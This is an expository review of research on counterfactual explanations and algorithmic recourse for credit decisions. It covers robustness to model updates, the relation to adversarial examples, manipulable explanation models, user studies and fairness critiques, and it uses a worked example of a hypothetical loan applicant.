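| Requirement | Share of cases in which it is possible |
|---|---|
| Satisfy one model, on average | 92.5% |
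| Satisfy every model, with a different change for each if necessary | 64.4% |
| Satisfy every model with the same change | 57.2% |

Most of the loss occurs between the first two rows, because at least one of the 24 models often requires a larger change than the budget allows. Conflicts between the models add only another seven points. With a budget of 5, Jabbari's algorithm found a change that satisfied all 24 models in 99.7% of cases.

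The algorithm, ORPM, starts by giving every model equal weight. It finds the change within the budget that has the best weighted average score, gives more weight to the models that score this change worst, and repeats these two steps, usually 200 times. It tries to get as far past the models' decision boundaries as the budget allows.

A change that works on the current models may fail on a new one. In another test, Jabbari looked for changes that 12 neural networks would all accept, then tried them on 50 new networks with different random starts and different subsets of the features. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, a solver that returned the smallest such change found one that all 12 original networks accepted for 92% of people, but none of its changes were accepted by all 50 new networks. ORPM also found changes that the original 12 accepted for 92% of people, and all 50 new networks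 accepted its changes for 90%. On the German credit data, ORPM's changes were accepted by all 12 original networks for 94% of people, but by all 50 new ones for 20%.

Checking more models helps little if the search still looks for the closest point, because the closest point that 12 models all accept lies on the boundary of at least one of them. Requiring all 50 models to approve a change is a demanding standard, since a lender will replace its model with only one other, and networks trained on different features disagree more than networks that have simply been retrained.

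*ElliCE* (2026) protects against a whole region of nearly optimal models instead of a list. In Jabbari's comparison on linear models, neither approach was always better. On Give Me Some Credit, with a budget of 50, both approaches produced changes that always worked on all 24 listed models. When tested on 50 new models, ElliCE's changes worked on all of them for 99% of people, while ORPM's never did. On the German data, with a budget of 5, ORPM's changes worked on all the new models for 99% of people and ElliCE's for 27%.

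Requiring one change to satisfy many models can also widen the gaps between groups. For the linear models, the gap in success rates between people under 40 and older people in Give Me Some Credit fell from 36.7 percentage points at a budget of 5 to 19.6 at a budget of 10. But on COMPAS, the gap between women and men rose from 7.0 points at a budget of 1 to 16.5 at a budget of 2. The confidence intervals are often wide, so these figures are better evidence that such gaps exist than of their exact size.

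### When many people follow the advice

The advice itself can change the next model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens software engineers with a model that rewards a master's degree and frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company tells rejected applicants to be more active, and some of them install a tool that generates the activity automatically. Once enough people do this, activity no longer indicates skill. When the company refits its model, the new model gives activity less weight, and the company rejects the people who followed its advice.

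Advice is performatively valid if everyone who would be accepted by the original model after following it is also accepted by the best model fitted afterwards, whatever share of the new data comes from people who took the advice. König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, this can fail in only two ways. The advice may change an effect of the quality the model predicts (GitHub activity, for example, is an effect of skill), or such an effect may influence who gets the advice or what it says.

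The second problem can spoil even sensible advice. In one of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55% of those are qualified, just above the company's threshold of 50%. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub. Among people without one, only the qualified are active, so the company rejects exactly the unqualified ones and advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but these people were less able to work independently to begin with, which the company can't observe, and only 18% of them become qualified. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to 43%. After refitting its model, the company rejects every degree holder, including those who had a degree from the start.

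König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice on artificial data and on a model of college admissions: ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse in the style of Karimi and colleagues, and a version that recommends the easiest action likely to make the person truly qualified. They then refitted the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions test, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for the first two kinds and didn't change for the third. The researchers had deliberately made the effects of being qualified easier to change than its causes, so the test shows how bad the results can be when the easiest change doesn't make a person qualified.

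Measuring distance by what people find easy can lead to advice that doesn't make them more likely to repay. The hypothetical applicant may find card debt easy to reduce because a relative will lend her the money, but that loan makes her no more likely to repay the bank. If many applicants do the same, low card debt will become a weaker predictor of repayment, and the next model may give it less weight. Advice that improves people's ability to repay would stay useful for longer, but the lender would have to know what causes repayment, and the applicant might have to do something harder.

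### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A well-known one is a 3D-printed turtle that image software labels a rifle. Searching for an adversarial example is almost the same as searching for a counterfactual, since in both cases you look for a small change that produces a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

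For the invented lender, the two searches can give identical answers. DeepFool, a standard attack, repeatedly takes the shortest Euclidean step to the boundary of a linear approximation of the model. The lender's model is linear, so one step is enough. If the features are scaled by their MADs, that step ends at the applicant's closest counterfactual under the squared distance, which changes all four features a little.

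Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that, with suitable settings, Wachter's search matches DeepFool and another adversarial attack when the model is roughly linear near the original point. On census and reoffending data, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings correlated most strongly, at 0.90 to 1.00, when the attack and the explanation method were of the same type. They used Euclidean distance and let every feature change, including those a lender would hold fixed, so a search with stricter limits might resemble an attack less.

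Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats them as formally equivalent, with the difference being that people can understand a change in income but not a change in scattered pixels. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* argues against this using the case of a perfect classifier. Such a classifier would still have counterfactuals, because some inputs get other predictions, but it would have no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies an input. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

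If this reply is correct, the lender can't find the problem by running the model, because the model does approve the altered applicant. The lender needs evidence that someone with those values would repay. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. The counterfactual "With two more pets, you would have been approved" is true, but it is embarrassing for the lender.

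### Approvals with no real case behind them

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test for counterfactuals that get the desired prediction through a quirk of the model. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model correctly gives the desired prediction, and the prediction stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model gives the desired prediction but there is no such training case.

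A computer can't check every point on a path, so the test approximates one:

1. Find the nearest real case to the counterfactual that the model correctly gives the desired prediction.
2. Scatter many random points in a ball around the counterfactual that reaches as far as that case, and keep those with the desired prediction.
3. Link points that are very close together. If a chain of links joins the counterfactual to the real case, it is justified.
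4. If not, widen the ball to reach the next nearest real case and try again, until a chain appears or the real cases run out.

To see how common the pockets are, Laugel and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the area around each original point. Between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified pocket nearby, depending on the dataset and model. The 81% came from recidivism data, where on average 27% of the nearby points with the desired prediction were unjustified.

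They then ran three counterfactual methods on the cases where that share was at least a quarter. On the recidivism data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals were justified, but on a small dataset of iris flowers the figure fell to 63% for two of the methods. So the pockets are common, but a search doesn't necessarily end in one. Methods that accepted longer distances tended to do slightly better.

The invented lender's model would always pass this test because it is linear, so its approved points form a single connected region. The test is more useful for forests and neural networks, though it can miss a pocket if the random points are too sparse. Passing it is also weaker evidence than applying plausibility limits during the search, because a path may lead to a real case even if the counterfactual describes a person who could not exist.

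Another option is to repair the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) takes counterfactuals from partway through the search, while the changes are still tiny, and uses them as adversarial examples during training. The resulting models are more robust to adversarial examples and have more plausible counterfactuals.

### Models trained to mislead

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest lender could train a model to pass a fairness audit that compares how large a change men and women need for approval. The model's counterfactuals look about equally demanding for both groups, but after a small alteration to the favoured group's inputs, the same search finds much easier changes for that group.

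The trick relies on searches that follow the gradient and can get stuck in local minima. Across two datasets and four such methods, the alteration reduced the favoured group's changes by a factor of 1.8 to 20, mostly with little loss of accuracy. The misleading counterfactuals didn't look unusual, so checking for outliers would not have exposed them.

Slack and colleagues tested three defences on data about crime in US communities. Starting the search from a randomly shifted copy of the original point reduced the advantage to 1.2 times, and the manipulated model was 75% accurate, compared with 81% for an unmanipulated one. Letting the search change fewer features also weakened the manipulation. So did using a smaller network, but one with a quarter of the parameters was only 72% accurate. An exact search, where feasible, would avoid the local minima that the manipulation depends on.

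### How much margin to ask for

A margin doesn't help someone contesting last month's refusal, because the model that refused her is fixed and the closest counterfactual is the most informative about it. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* points out that a more distant counterfactual may include changes that made no difference. If a woman hears that a man with a higher income would have got the loan, she may think her sex counted against her when only the income mattered. A lender that adds a margin should therefore label it, for example by saying that £3,000 would have been enough in March but £3,500 is safer for next time.

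Someone who plans to reapply needs a margin, but each pound added to the target makes her less likely to reach it. Suppose the applicant puts her chances of cutting her card debt by £3,000, £3,500 and £4,000 at 70%, 60% and 40%. Suppose also that the next model's constant is normally distributed with a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that nothing else in the formula changes.

| Target | Margin | She reaches it | The new model approves her | Both |
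|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | 0 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| £3,500 | 0.1 | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| £4,000 | 0.2 | 40% | 98% | 39% |

The middle target is best for her, although it is neither the closest nor the most robust. With a more stable model or a tighter household budget, the best target would be lower. She can't get a margin above 0.2 just by paying down her card, because she owes only £4,000 on it.

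Advice can also stop working over time. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) proves an upper limit on how often advice fails over a given period, which depends on how much the data and the model change. It also notes that some people may prefer advice that slowly becomes less reliable to advice that is harder to follow. A lender could take on the risk of its own model updates by promising to judge an applicant by the old model if she reapplies within a year.

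## Whether people accept and use the closest counterfactual

Most of the methods described so far assume that people will find a smaller change more convincing, or more worth making, than a larger one, but few researchers have tested this. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, count more than 350 algorithms for producing counterfactuals. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite an earlier review of 117 papers, which found that only 21% included any test with users.

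### Accepting the refusal and acting on the advice

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the assumption on 362 people in Japan who had jobs, no existing loans and an interest in a car loan. Each filled in a profile with 16 features, such as education, position at work, working hours and use of Facebook, and imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income. Two weeks later, they all learned that an AI system had turned them down.

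Each participant then received five plans for getting approved. Each plan was the profile of a person who earned at least a third more than the participant, drawn from a pool of 4,057 people. One plan changed as few features as possible, one had the smallest total change (with each numeric feature divided by its range), and three were chosen at random. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. The researchers dropped 72 ratings of plans that included a change the participant had called impossible, which left 1,738.

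Participants' ratings of how reasonable a plan was had no detectable relationship with the number of features it changed or its total distance. Participants reacted with disbelief to some of the smallest plans. One, whose plan changed only their education from junior college to university, wrote "That's it?" and rated it 2. Another, whose plan changed ten features and promoted them from employee to president, gave the top rating because the difference in careers was so large.

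People were most willing to act on plans that required the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the required changes grew, then levelled off.

The finding on acceptance is weaker than it looks because no plan named the real cause of the refusal. Under a hidden rule, every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income was refused, but the researchers had left income out of the profiles so that the plans wouldn't all recommend a raise. One participant rightly rejected a plan that consisted only of teleworking a little more, which would not have changed the decision. People might find a small change easier to believe when it would have been enough, as with the £3,000 of card debt in the invented loan example.

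The levelling off in willingness to act matters less for the closest counterfactual than it may seem, because some of the plans changed 14 of the 16 features. A search for the smallest change would return such a plan only if no smaller one existed. Among the small plans that a search might return, people preferred the smaller ones. Tominaga and colleagues conclude that a search should have a firm upper limit on distance.

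### Whose weights predict the choice

Participants in the car-loan study also rated plans differently from one another, and Tominaga and colleagues suggest building these differences into the distance. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, using an artificial lender whose model considered income, credit score, employment type, education and the amount requested.

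In a pilot, 20 crowdworkers each looked at 20 refused applications and chose between two ways of getting each one approved. One option was closer by the ordinary range-scaled distance, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. Participants chose the option with the smaller ordinary distance 63.81% of the time, and the one that changed fewer features 69.51% of the time.

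Choudhury and colleagues present these figures as a failure of the standard measures, since tossing a coin would have matched half the choices. But the researchers' own weights, which were guesses about what other people find difficult, did worse than using no weights, matching only about 36%. The participants' explanations suggest that this happened because people disagree about which features are hard to change. One ranked the loan amount as the easiest, and another ranked it as the hardest.

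The main study therefore gave each person their own weights. Of 43 people recruited, largely through a US university, 41 completed two interviews of about an hour. In the first interview, they each chose between two plans in 25 cases, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. Rawal and Lakkaraju had tried this method only in simulations, and this was its first test with real people. In the second interview, each participant saw up to 15 new pairs in which one plan was better by the ordinary distance and the other was better by the participant's own weights.

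On average, participants chose the plan favoured by their own weights 80.2% of the time. Fourteen did so in more than 90% of cases, and only two chose the other plan more than half the time. This is good evidence that people's preferences between plans are stable from one interview to the next, and that 25 questions are enough to learn a useful amount about those preferences when there are five features, but it doesn't show that participants would carry out the plans they chose.

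Participants showed no clear preference for round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29, although Choudhury and colleagues had also expected people to like them. Participants chose the rounded version about half the time, and those who did usually gave a reason other than the rounding.

### A limit first, then a weighted distance

In the pilot, people had sometimes chosen a plan only because the alternative demanded something absurd. To look for such limits, the interviewers made each participant's preferred plan steadily harder. If a participant preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing $1,000 less, the interviewer raised the target income to $6,000, then $6,500, continuing until the participant switched to the smaller loan or turned down both.

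From the answers, the researchers built the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model (AWP), which describes a choice in two stages:

1. Discard every plan that moves any feature k further than the person will accept, so that |x′ₖ − xₖ| > αₖ, where αₖ is that person's limit for the feature.
2. From the plans that remain, choose the one with the smallest Σₖ cₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ, where cₖ is the person's own changeability weight.

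The limits can rule out the plan with the smallest weighted distance. In the earlier example, the invented applicant's weights gave distances (scaled by MADs instead of ranges) of 3 for paying off £3,000 of card debt, 4 for saving £6,000 and 6 for a £12,000 raise. Suppose she could save £6,000 but can't imagine paying off more than £2,000 of debt or getting a raise of more than £6,000. The first stage removes the debt plan and the raise, so she chooses the savings plan.

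Choudhury and colleagues report that AWP correctly predicted 84.37% of choices, or 27 of 32. Those 32 were the only cases, out of 369 in the second interviews, in which both plans were within the participant's limits. Even if the cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also used the same interviews to design the model, and they acknowledge that it needs a test on new data. They describe the result as a 34% improvement over ordinary distance, but that compares it with the pilot, which involved different people and pairs of plans.

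The 84.37% also doesn't measure how well the first stage works, because the researchers counted only cases that had already passed it. The evidence for the limits comes from questioning that would have led almost everyone to a stopping point if it went on long enough. When a participant switched to the other plan, weighted distance alone could explain the switch, since the preferred plan had become the more difficult one. Refusals of both plans are better evidence of limits, and so are the reasons people gave. One participant said that an income rise of more than 20% would mean changing jobs, and a single weight on income can't represent that jump in difficulty.

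### What people regard as changeable

Designers may misjudge what people can change, even when they only have to decide which of two features is easier to change. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose the more useful of two counterfactuals about heartburn, a car accident or a refused loan. One counterfactual named a direct cause, such as having less stomach acid. The other named an earlier cause that the researchers thought was easier to act on, such as eating a banana instead of fried chicken. At the end, participants ranked the features by how easily they could change them.

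The 49 people with usable questionnaires gave 637 answers, and in 402 of them (63%) they preferred the counterfactual they had ranked as easier to act on. For the loan, the share was only 57%, which was not statistically significant. The overall result was highly significant, but the test treated all answers as independent, although each person gave 13. A safer figure is the 76% of participants who chose the more actionable option more often than the less actionable one.

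The researchers' expectations about what was actionable matched the participants' rankings in only 396 of the 637 answers. In the loan scenario, people chose the option they found more actionable 111 times, and in 73 of those cases the researchers had expected that option to be less actionable. Choudhury and colleagues made this mistake with their fixed weights, and any lender that fills in an action set for its customers could make it too.

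Tominaga and colleagues cite another study on this question, by Kirfel and Liefgreen (2021), whose title states that actionability affects how people perceive counterfactual explanations. They note that the study did not base its explanations on participants' own profiles.

### Following the advice when circumstances get in the way

Upadhyay and colleagues gave people a task that required using an explanation. Participants played careers advisers to students who had been refused an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and each course would add one star. The adviser could choose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. The student needed to be accepted when she reapplied, and as soon as possible, because she was struggling to pay her rent.

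Half the refusals came with the closest counterfactual, which gave the star ratings that would have been enough. The other half came with reason codes, the kind of explanation that credit-scoring companies already use. These listed the three most important skills in order, but not how many stars the student needed.

In the first experiment, the researchers analysed data from 100 participants. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, although the researchers had expected counterfactuals to lead to more acceptances. Copying the counterfactual would always have led to acceptance, so the more than a fifth of plans that failed with counterfactuals did so because participants departed from them, some of them to save time.

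The explanations differed more in how long the successful plans took:

| Timetable | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual's courses fit into two semesters | 2.00 semesters | 2.08 semesters |
| The counterfactual's courses take three semesters, but another plan takes two | 2.90 semesters | 2.47 semesters |

When the counterfactual fit the timetable, copying it was slightly faster. When it didn't, most participants copied it anyway, and the student waited longer. With reason codes, more participants mentioned the time pressure and looked for another combination. Yet 74% said they preferred the counterfactual.

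Two further experiments tried to improve the explanations. Adding the size of each skill's importance to the reason codes made no significant difference. Giving people two counterfactuals instead of one led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but students still waited longer when the timetable didn't fit.

The experiment is strong evidence against sending everyone the unweighted closest counterfactual, because the algorithm measured distance in stars and did not account for the timetable. It is weaker evidence against counterfactuals in general, because a search that put a high enough weight on third-semester courses would have found the one winning combination that fitted into two semesters on the awkward timetable. The invented applicant's pay scale is a similar case. A lender that asks about it can look for a change she can make. If the lender never asks, a list of the factors that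 matter most may help her more than an instruction to earn £42,000.

### Learning how the model decides

A small change has a different advantage when an explanation is used to teach people how a model behaves. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people played a game in which they fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew faster with more of one plant, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of a second plant or at least four of a third. Players didn't know this rule. The game had 12 rounds, and after every two, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result.

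One group saw the closest counterfactual, and the other saw a plausible one, which had to be a combination that occurred in the training data. The researchers expected the plausible counterfactuals to teach people more, but by the last two rounds, players who saw the closest ones had significantly larger packs.

The groups didn't differ in how useful they found the feedback or in how well they could name the plants that mattered, so the players who did better couldn't explain why. The analysis covered 74 of the 100 people recruited. The researchers excluded 16 from the plausible group and 10 from the other, mostly for careless answers, and these exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

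Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility didn't help because nobody knows what aliens usually eat. But a loan applicant has some idea of what people earn and save. Smaller changes may also have been easier to learn from, since a player who sees one plant change knows which plant to think about. Players gave up nothing by changing a meal, so the result concerns how informative small changes are and doesn't show whether people would rather make them.

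Warren and colleagues tested how people learned with an app that predicted whether somebody was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The 127 participants made 40 predictions with feedback and then 40 without. After each of the first 40, one group read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. A second group read a cause ("John was over the limit because he drank 5 units"), and a third was told only the outcome.

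Over both rounds, the counterfactual group predicted correctly 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the group without explanations 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual group and the group without explanations was statistically significant. Counterfactuals were much more satisfying than causal explanations and inspired more trust. Choudhury and colleagues report that in two later experiments by the same team, with more than 330 participants, counterfactuals did improve accuracy more than causal explanations.

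The kind of feature people were considering made a larger difference. Whichever explanation they had read, their predictions improved between the two rounds when they were asked to consider gender or whether the person had a full stomach, but not when they were asked to consider weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. This may be because some features had more possible values than others. The cases contained 60 different drinking times but only two values for stomach fullness.

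These results give some reason to question Gower's distance, because it weights changes of category heavily and so steers a search away from the features that people learned about most easily. But features that are easy to learn about may be impossible to change, and people predicted best from gender.

#### Points, ranges and controls

A single point may not be the best explanation to show people. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people explanations of refused loans. Half saw an exact point, such as an income of $854. The others saw a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and any combination of values within all the ranges would be approved. Participants then answered 12 questions about which changes would work, whether an altered application would be approved, and which feature was closest to causing another refusal.

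| Measure | Exact point | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Using numbers, sentences or a diagram made no significant difference to people's understanding, but those shown diagrams finished about two minutes sooner than those shown sentences.

Part of the difference between points and ranges comes from the questions, because people with ranges could often look up the answer, while people with a point had to guess what happened around it. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging an application by how near it was to the counterfactual. This method is unreliable because a nearby application may be on the wrong side of the decision boundary, especially if the counterfactual is the closest one. For the invented applicant, "a card debt of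 £1,000 or less" would be just as true as "a card debt of £1,000", and she would know which side of the boundary to stay on.

Ranges didn't make the model's behaviour seem reasonable. Across both groups, 69 people wondered why the lender wanted particular values, especially when an explanation recommended borrowing more. A few suspected the lender was predatory.

Letting people control the search doesn't necessarily help them learn. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), 64 people studied a model through counterfactuals in a laboratory. One group could set feature weights and exclude features, another had settings that the computer varied at random, and a third had fixed settings. Everyone could generate new counterfactuals as often as they liked.

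The groups didn't differ in how well they understood the model or how satisfied they were. Those in control reported the most mental effort and frustration, and those with fixed settings thought they understood the model best. However, participants had no application of their own to improve, so the weights couldn't reflect personal preferences. The study gives reason to doubt that setting weights teaches people about a model, but Choudhury and colleagues' results suggest that it could get them a better plan.

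### Why the results differ

The studies put people in very different positions:

| Study | Whose case it was | What people did | Payment for doing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tominaga and colleagues | Their own profile | Rated five plans | None |
| Choudhury and colleagues | An imagined application | Chose between two plans | None |
| Butz and colleagues | An imagined person's | Chose between two explanations | None mentioned |
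| Upadhyay and colleagues | An invented student's | Chose courses | Up to $0.10 per student |
| Kuhl and colleagues | Their own moves in a game | Chose meals in 12 rounds | $2 for the ten best players |
| Warren and colleagues | Invented drinkers' | Predicted 80 outcomes | None |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Applications from a dataset | Answered 12 questions | Up to $2 |

Participants in the car-loan study rated each plan on its own, so they could give all five a low mark, and many of the longer plans probably deserved one. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, participants had to choose between two plans even if they would have followed neither, which makes a slight preference look like willingness.

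People's stated preferences also didn't reliably predict how well they did. The careers advisers preferred the explanation that made some students wait longer, and the alien-keepers who did better were no happier with their feedback than the others. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, people who thought they understood more tended to understand more, but self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

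In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants' roles also significantly affected how they rated explanations. Someone advising an invented student may follow instructions more or less closely than she would for herself, since she won't have to pay the rent or attend the courses. The same doubt applies to the human ratings that Williams and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues collected.

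No participant in these studies had to carry out a plan. One person in the car-loan study promised to work longer hours "in a heartbeat" if that was all it took, and gave the plan the highest possible rating. The loan was hypothetical, so the researchers could not check whether the person would have worked the extra hours.

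## What an explanation built on changeable features can hide

When the distance uses her own weights, the invented applicant learns that she would have got the loan with £3,000 less card debt. She doesn't learn that six more years in her job would also have been enough, although that was the closest change under the MAD-scaled distance. Her infinite weight on years in the job keeps that feature out of her explanation, however heavily the lender rewards it. The main objection to putting beliefs about changeability into the distance is that the better an explanation matches what a person can do, the less she may learn about how far the decision depended on things she can't change.

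### The same explanation from two different models

Suppose a second lender uses the same formula for women but adds 0.6 points to every man's score. The applicant scores −0.6 with either lender. At the second lender, a man with her income, savings, debt and years in the job would score 0 and get the loan, so her sex alone made the difference. A search that treats sex as immutable gives her the same correct explanation for both lenders, that a card debt of £1,000 would have been enough.

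The same thing can happen with any model. A search that holds a feature at its present value runs the model only on points with that value. If two models agree on all those points, the search returns the same counterfactual for both, even if they treat everyone else differently. Putting a finite weight on changes to the feature, instead of holding it fixed, helps only a little. Sex would then appear in the explanation if switching it counted as a smaller change than paying off £3,000, which depends on the weight somebody chooses.

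When the search can't change a protected feature such as race or sex, the feature's absence from the explanation is no evidence that it was irrelevant. Even when the search can change it, a feature the model uses may not appear. In the law-school experiment, race was one of the network's three inputs, but it was missing from the white students' explanations.

Testing protected features one at a time can also miss discrimination. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant might still not get an interview if she were white, or if she were a man, but would get one if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no features, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. Even testing them all would miss a lender whose model leaves out sex but disadvantages many women by rewarding long service, because changing the entry for sex would never alter the lender's decisions.

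Some inequalities don't show up in any one person's explanation. On mortgage data, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* found that rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men to get approval, even when the model met standard fairness criteria such as equal approval rates. Each woman's explanation could correctly state the change she needed, and only someone who compared many explanations would notice the pattern. In Budde and colleagues' simulation, there is a further gap that even this comparison would miss if it assumed everyone can change the same features.

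### Who decides what can change

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) is the best-known statement of the objection. Barocas and colleagues discuss counterfactuals together with the lists of reasons that US lenders send to rejected applicants, because both name a few features and leave out the rest. They argue that the choice of which features to name can't be neutral, and that it gives the lender a new kind of power over the applicant.

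They begin by arguing that people can change the same feature through different actions. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and each affects other features differently. If the invented applicant waits for a raise, her years in the job also increase, and each extra year is worth as many points as £2,000 of income. After two years she would need a raise of £8,000 instead of £12,000.

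Which feature an applicant should hear about also depends on how soon they need the loan and how long each change would take. Barocas and colleagues imagine a borrower who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. But if he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job straight away, he should hear about income. A lender looking at his file can't tell which situation he is in, or whether staying in his job to qualify would mean turning down one with better health insurance.

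Leaving a feature out of the explanation can also make the advice fail, as it did when the invented applicant changed employers to earn £42,000. Nobody had told her that years in the job counted. If she paid off £3,000 of card debt but changed employers on the same salary, the lender would refuse her again.

The lender therefore has to make assumptions about the applicant's life, and where her preferences are unclear, it can assume whatever suits it. For example, lenders offer loans at different interest rates, so an explanation has to target one of them. A lender could ask the applicant which rate she wants, pick the one it thinks is right for her, or pick the one that earns it the most. If she learns only how to qualify for the expensive loan, she may never find out that she could have qualified for a cheaper one.

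Barocas and colleagues show that lenders could abuse explanations in this way, but they don't document any lender doing so. Slack and colleagues had to train a model specially to produce misleading counterfactuals. A lender with something to hide could more easily get a similar result by adding features to its list of immutable ones, which would also look considerate.

### Asking the applicant, or giving her more options

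One reply is to let the applicant decide what she can change. This takes a good deal of power away from the lender, but Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in it. To tailor its advice properly, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, so it would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. People tell lawyers private things without feeling less free, but lawyers must act in their clients' interests, and lenders have no such duty to applicants. Barocas and colleagues suggest exploring a similar legal duty for institutions that explain their own decisions.

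A form that asks only what she can change, and not why, would reduce the privacy problem. But her explanation would still omit every feature she rules out, so the more features she honestly rules out, the less she may learn about the model.

The lender could also send several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. This reveals more about the decision only if some of them change features the applicant can't change. If the lender holds years in the job fixed and sends ten counterfactuals, none of them will include a change to years in the job.

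If the lender includes every feature, it may reveal its model. The four single changes in the invented example (£12,000 of income, £6,000 of savings, £3,000 of debt or six years) each supply exactly the missing points, so the weights on £1,000 of income, £1,000 of savings, £1,000 of debt repayment and one year in the job must be in the ratio 1:2:4:2. Anyone who knows that the model is linear can then work out how it would treat every other applicant. If the lender leaves out the fourth change, they can work out everything except the weight on years in the job.

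Real models are harder to copy, but Barocas and colleagues expect companies that worry about copying, or about applicants gaming the system, to give people little freedom to explore their models. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose how they generate explanations. Applicants would then know that the search held some features fixed.

### Whether understanding should come first

The third reply is to write separate explanations for separate purposes, which leaves open which purpose comes first. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that companies should always explain the main reasons for a decision and treat advice on changing it as an extra. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. It would have approved the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 a year more. They stipulate that age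 counted most, so an explanation that mentions only debt and income gives him something to act on but hides the reason he most needs to know, his age.

They also object that advice shifts responsibility onto its recipient. Suppose a fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains instead of furniture and books. The tenants could follow this advice in their next flats, but it is absurd as an explanation of the fire.

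The comparison is fair for a lender that discriminates, but less fair for one that turns down somebody with heavy debts, since that lender may be doing nothing wrong. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that responsibility sometimes lies with the applicant, but they argue that a company shouldn't assume this in advance.

The title of Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's paper refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. Similarly, a program can generate thousands of counterfactuals for one decision, so a company can keep looking until it finds one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want companies to register their method and assumptions beforehand and stick to them, even when the resulting explanation is unwelcome.

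#### Finding the main reason

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't provide a method for identifying the main reasons. They mention several possibilities, including closeness to the decision boundary, but measuring closeness again requires choosing a distance. Barocas and colleagues report another approach, suggested in the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons for the refusal.

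Suppose the applicants the invented lender only just approves have, on average, an income of £34,000, savings of £4,000, card debt of £5,000 and five years in their job.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Card debt | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Years in job | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

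Years in the job is the main reason she fell short. Card debt isn't a reason, since she owes less than the typical person who just passed, yet it is the only feature in her belief-weighted counterfactual. The two explanations are compatible because one describes where she fell short and the other describes the easiest way to make up the difference.

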